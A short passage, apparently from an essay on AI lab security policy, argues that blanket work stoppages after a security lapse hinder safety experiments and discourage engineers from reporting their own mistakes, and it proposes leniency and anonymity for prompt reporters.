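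A blanket stop also sets back safety work, because it halts the experiments that would show whether a model is safe. That is presumably why OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to its new secure environments first. The prospect of a stop can discourage reporting too. An engineer who discovers she left a connection open may hesitate to report it if doing so will stop the work of 200 colleagues. The company could make reporting easier by treating a prompt report as a reason for leniency, and by leaving her name out when it announces the stop.
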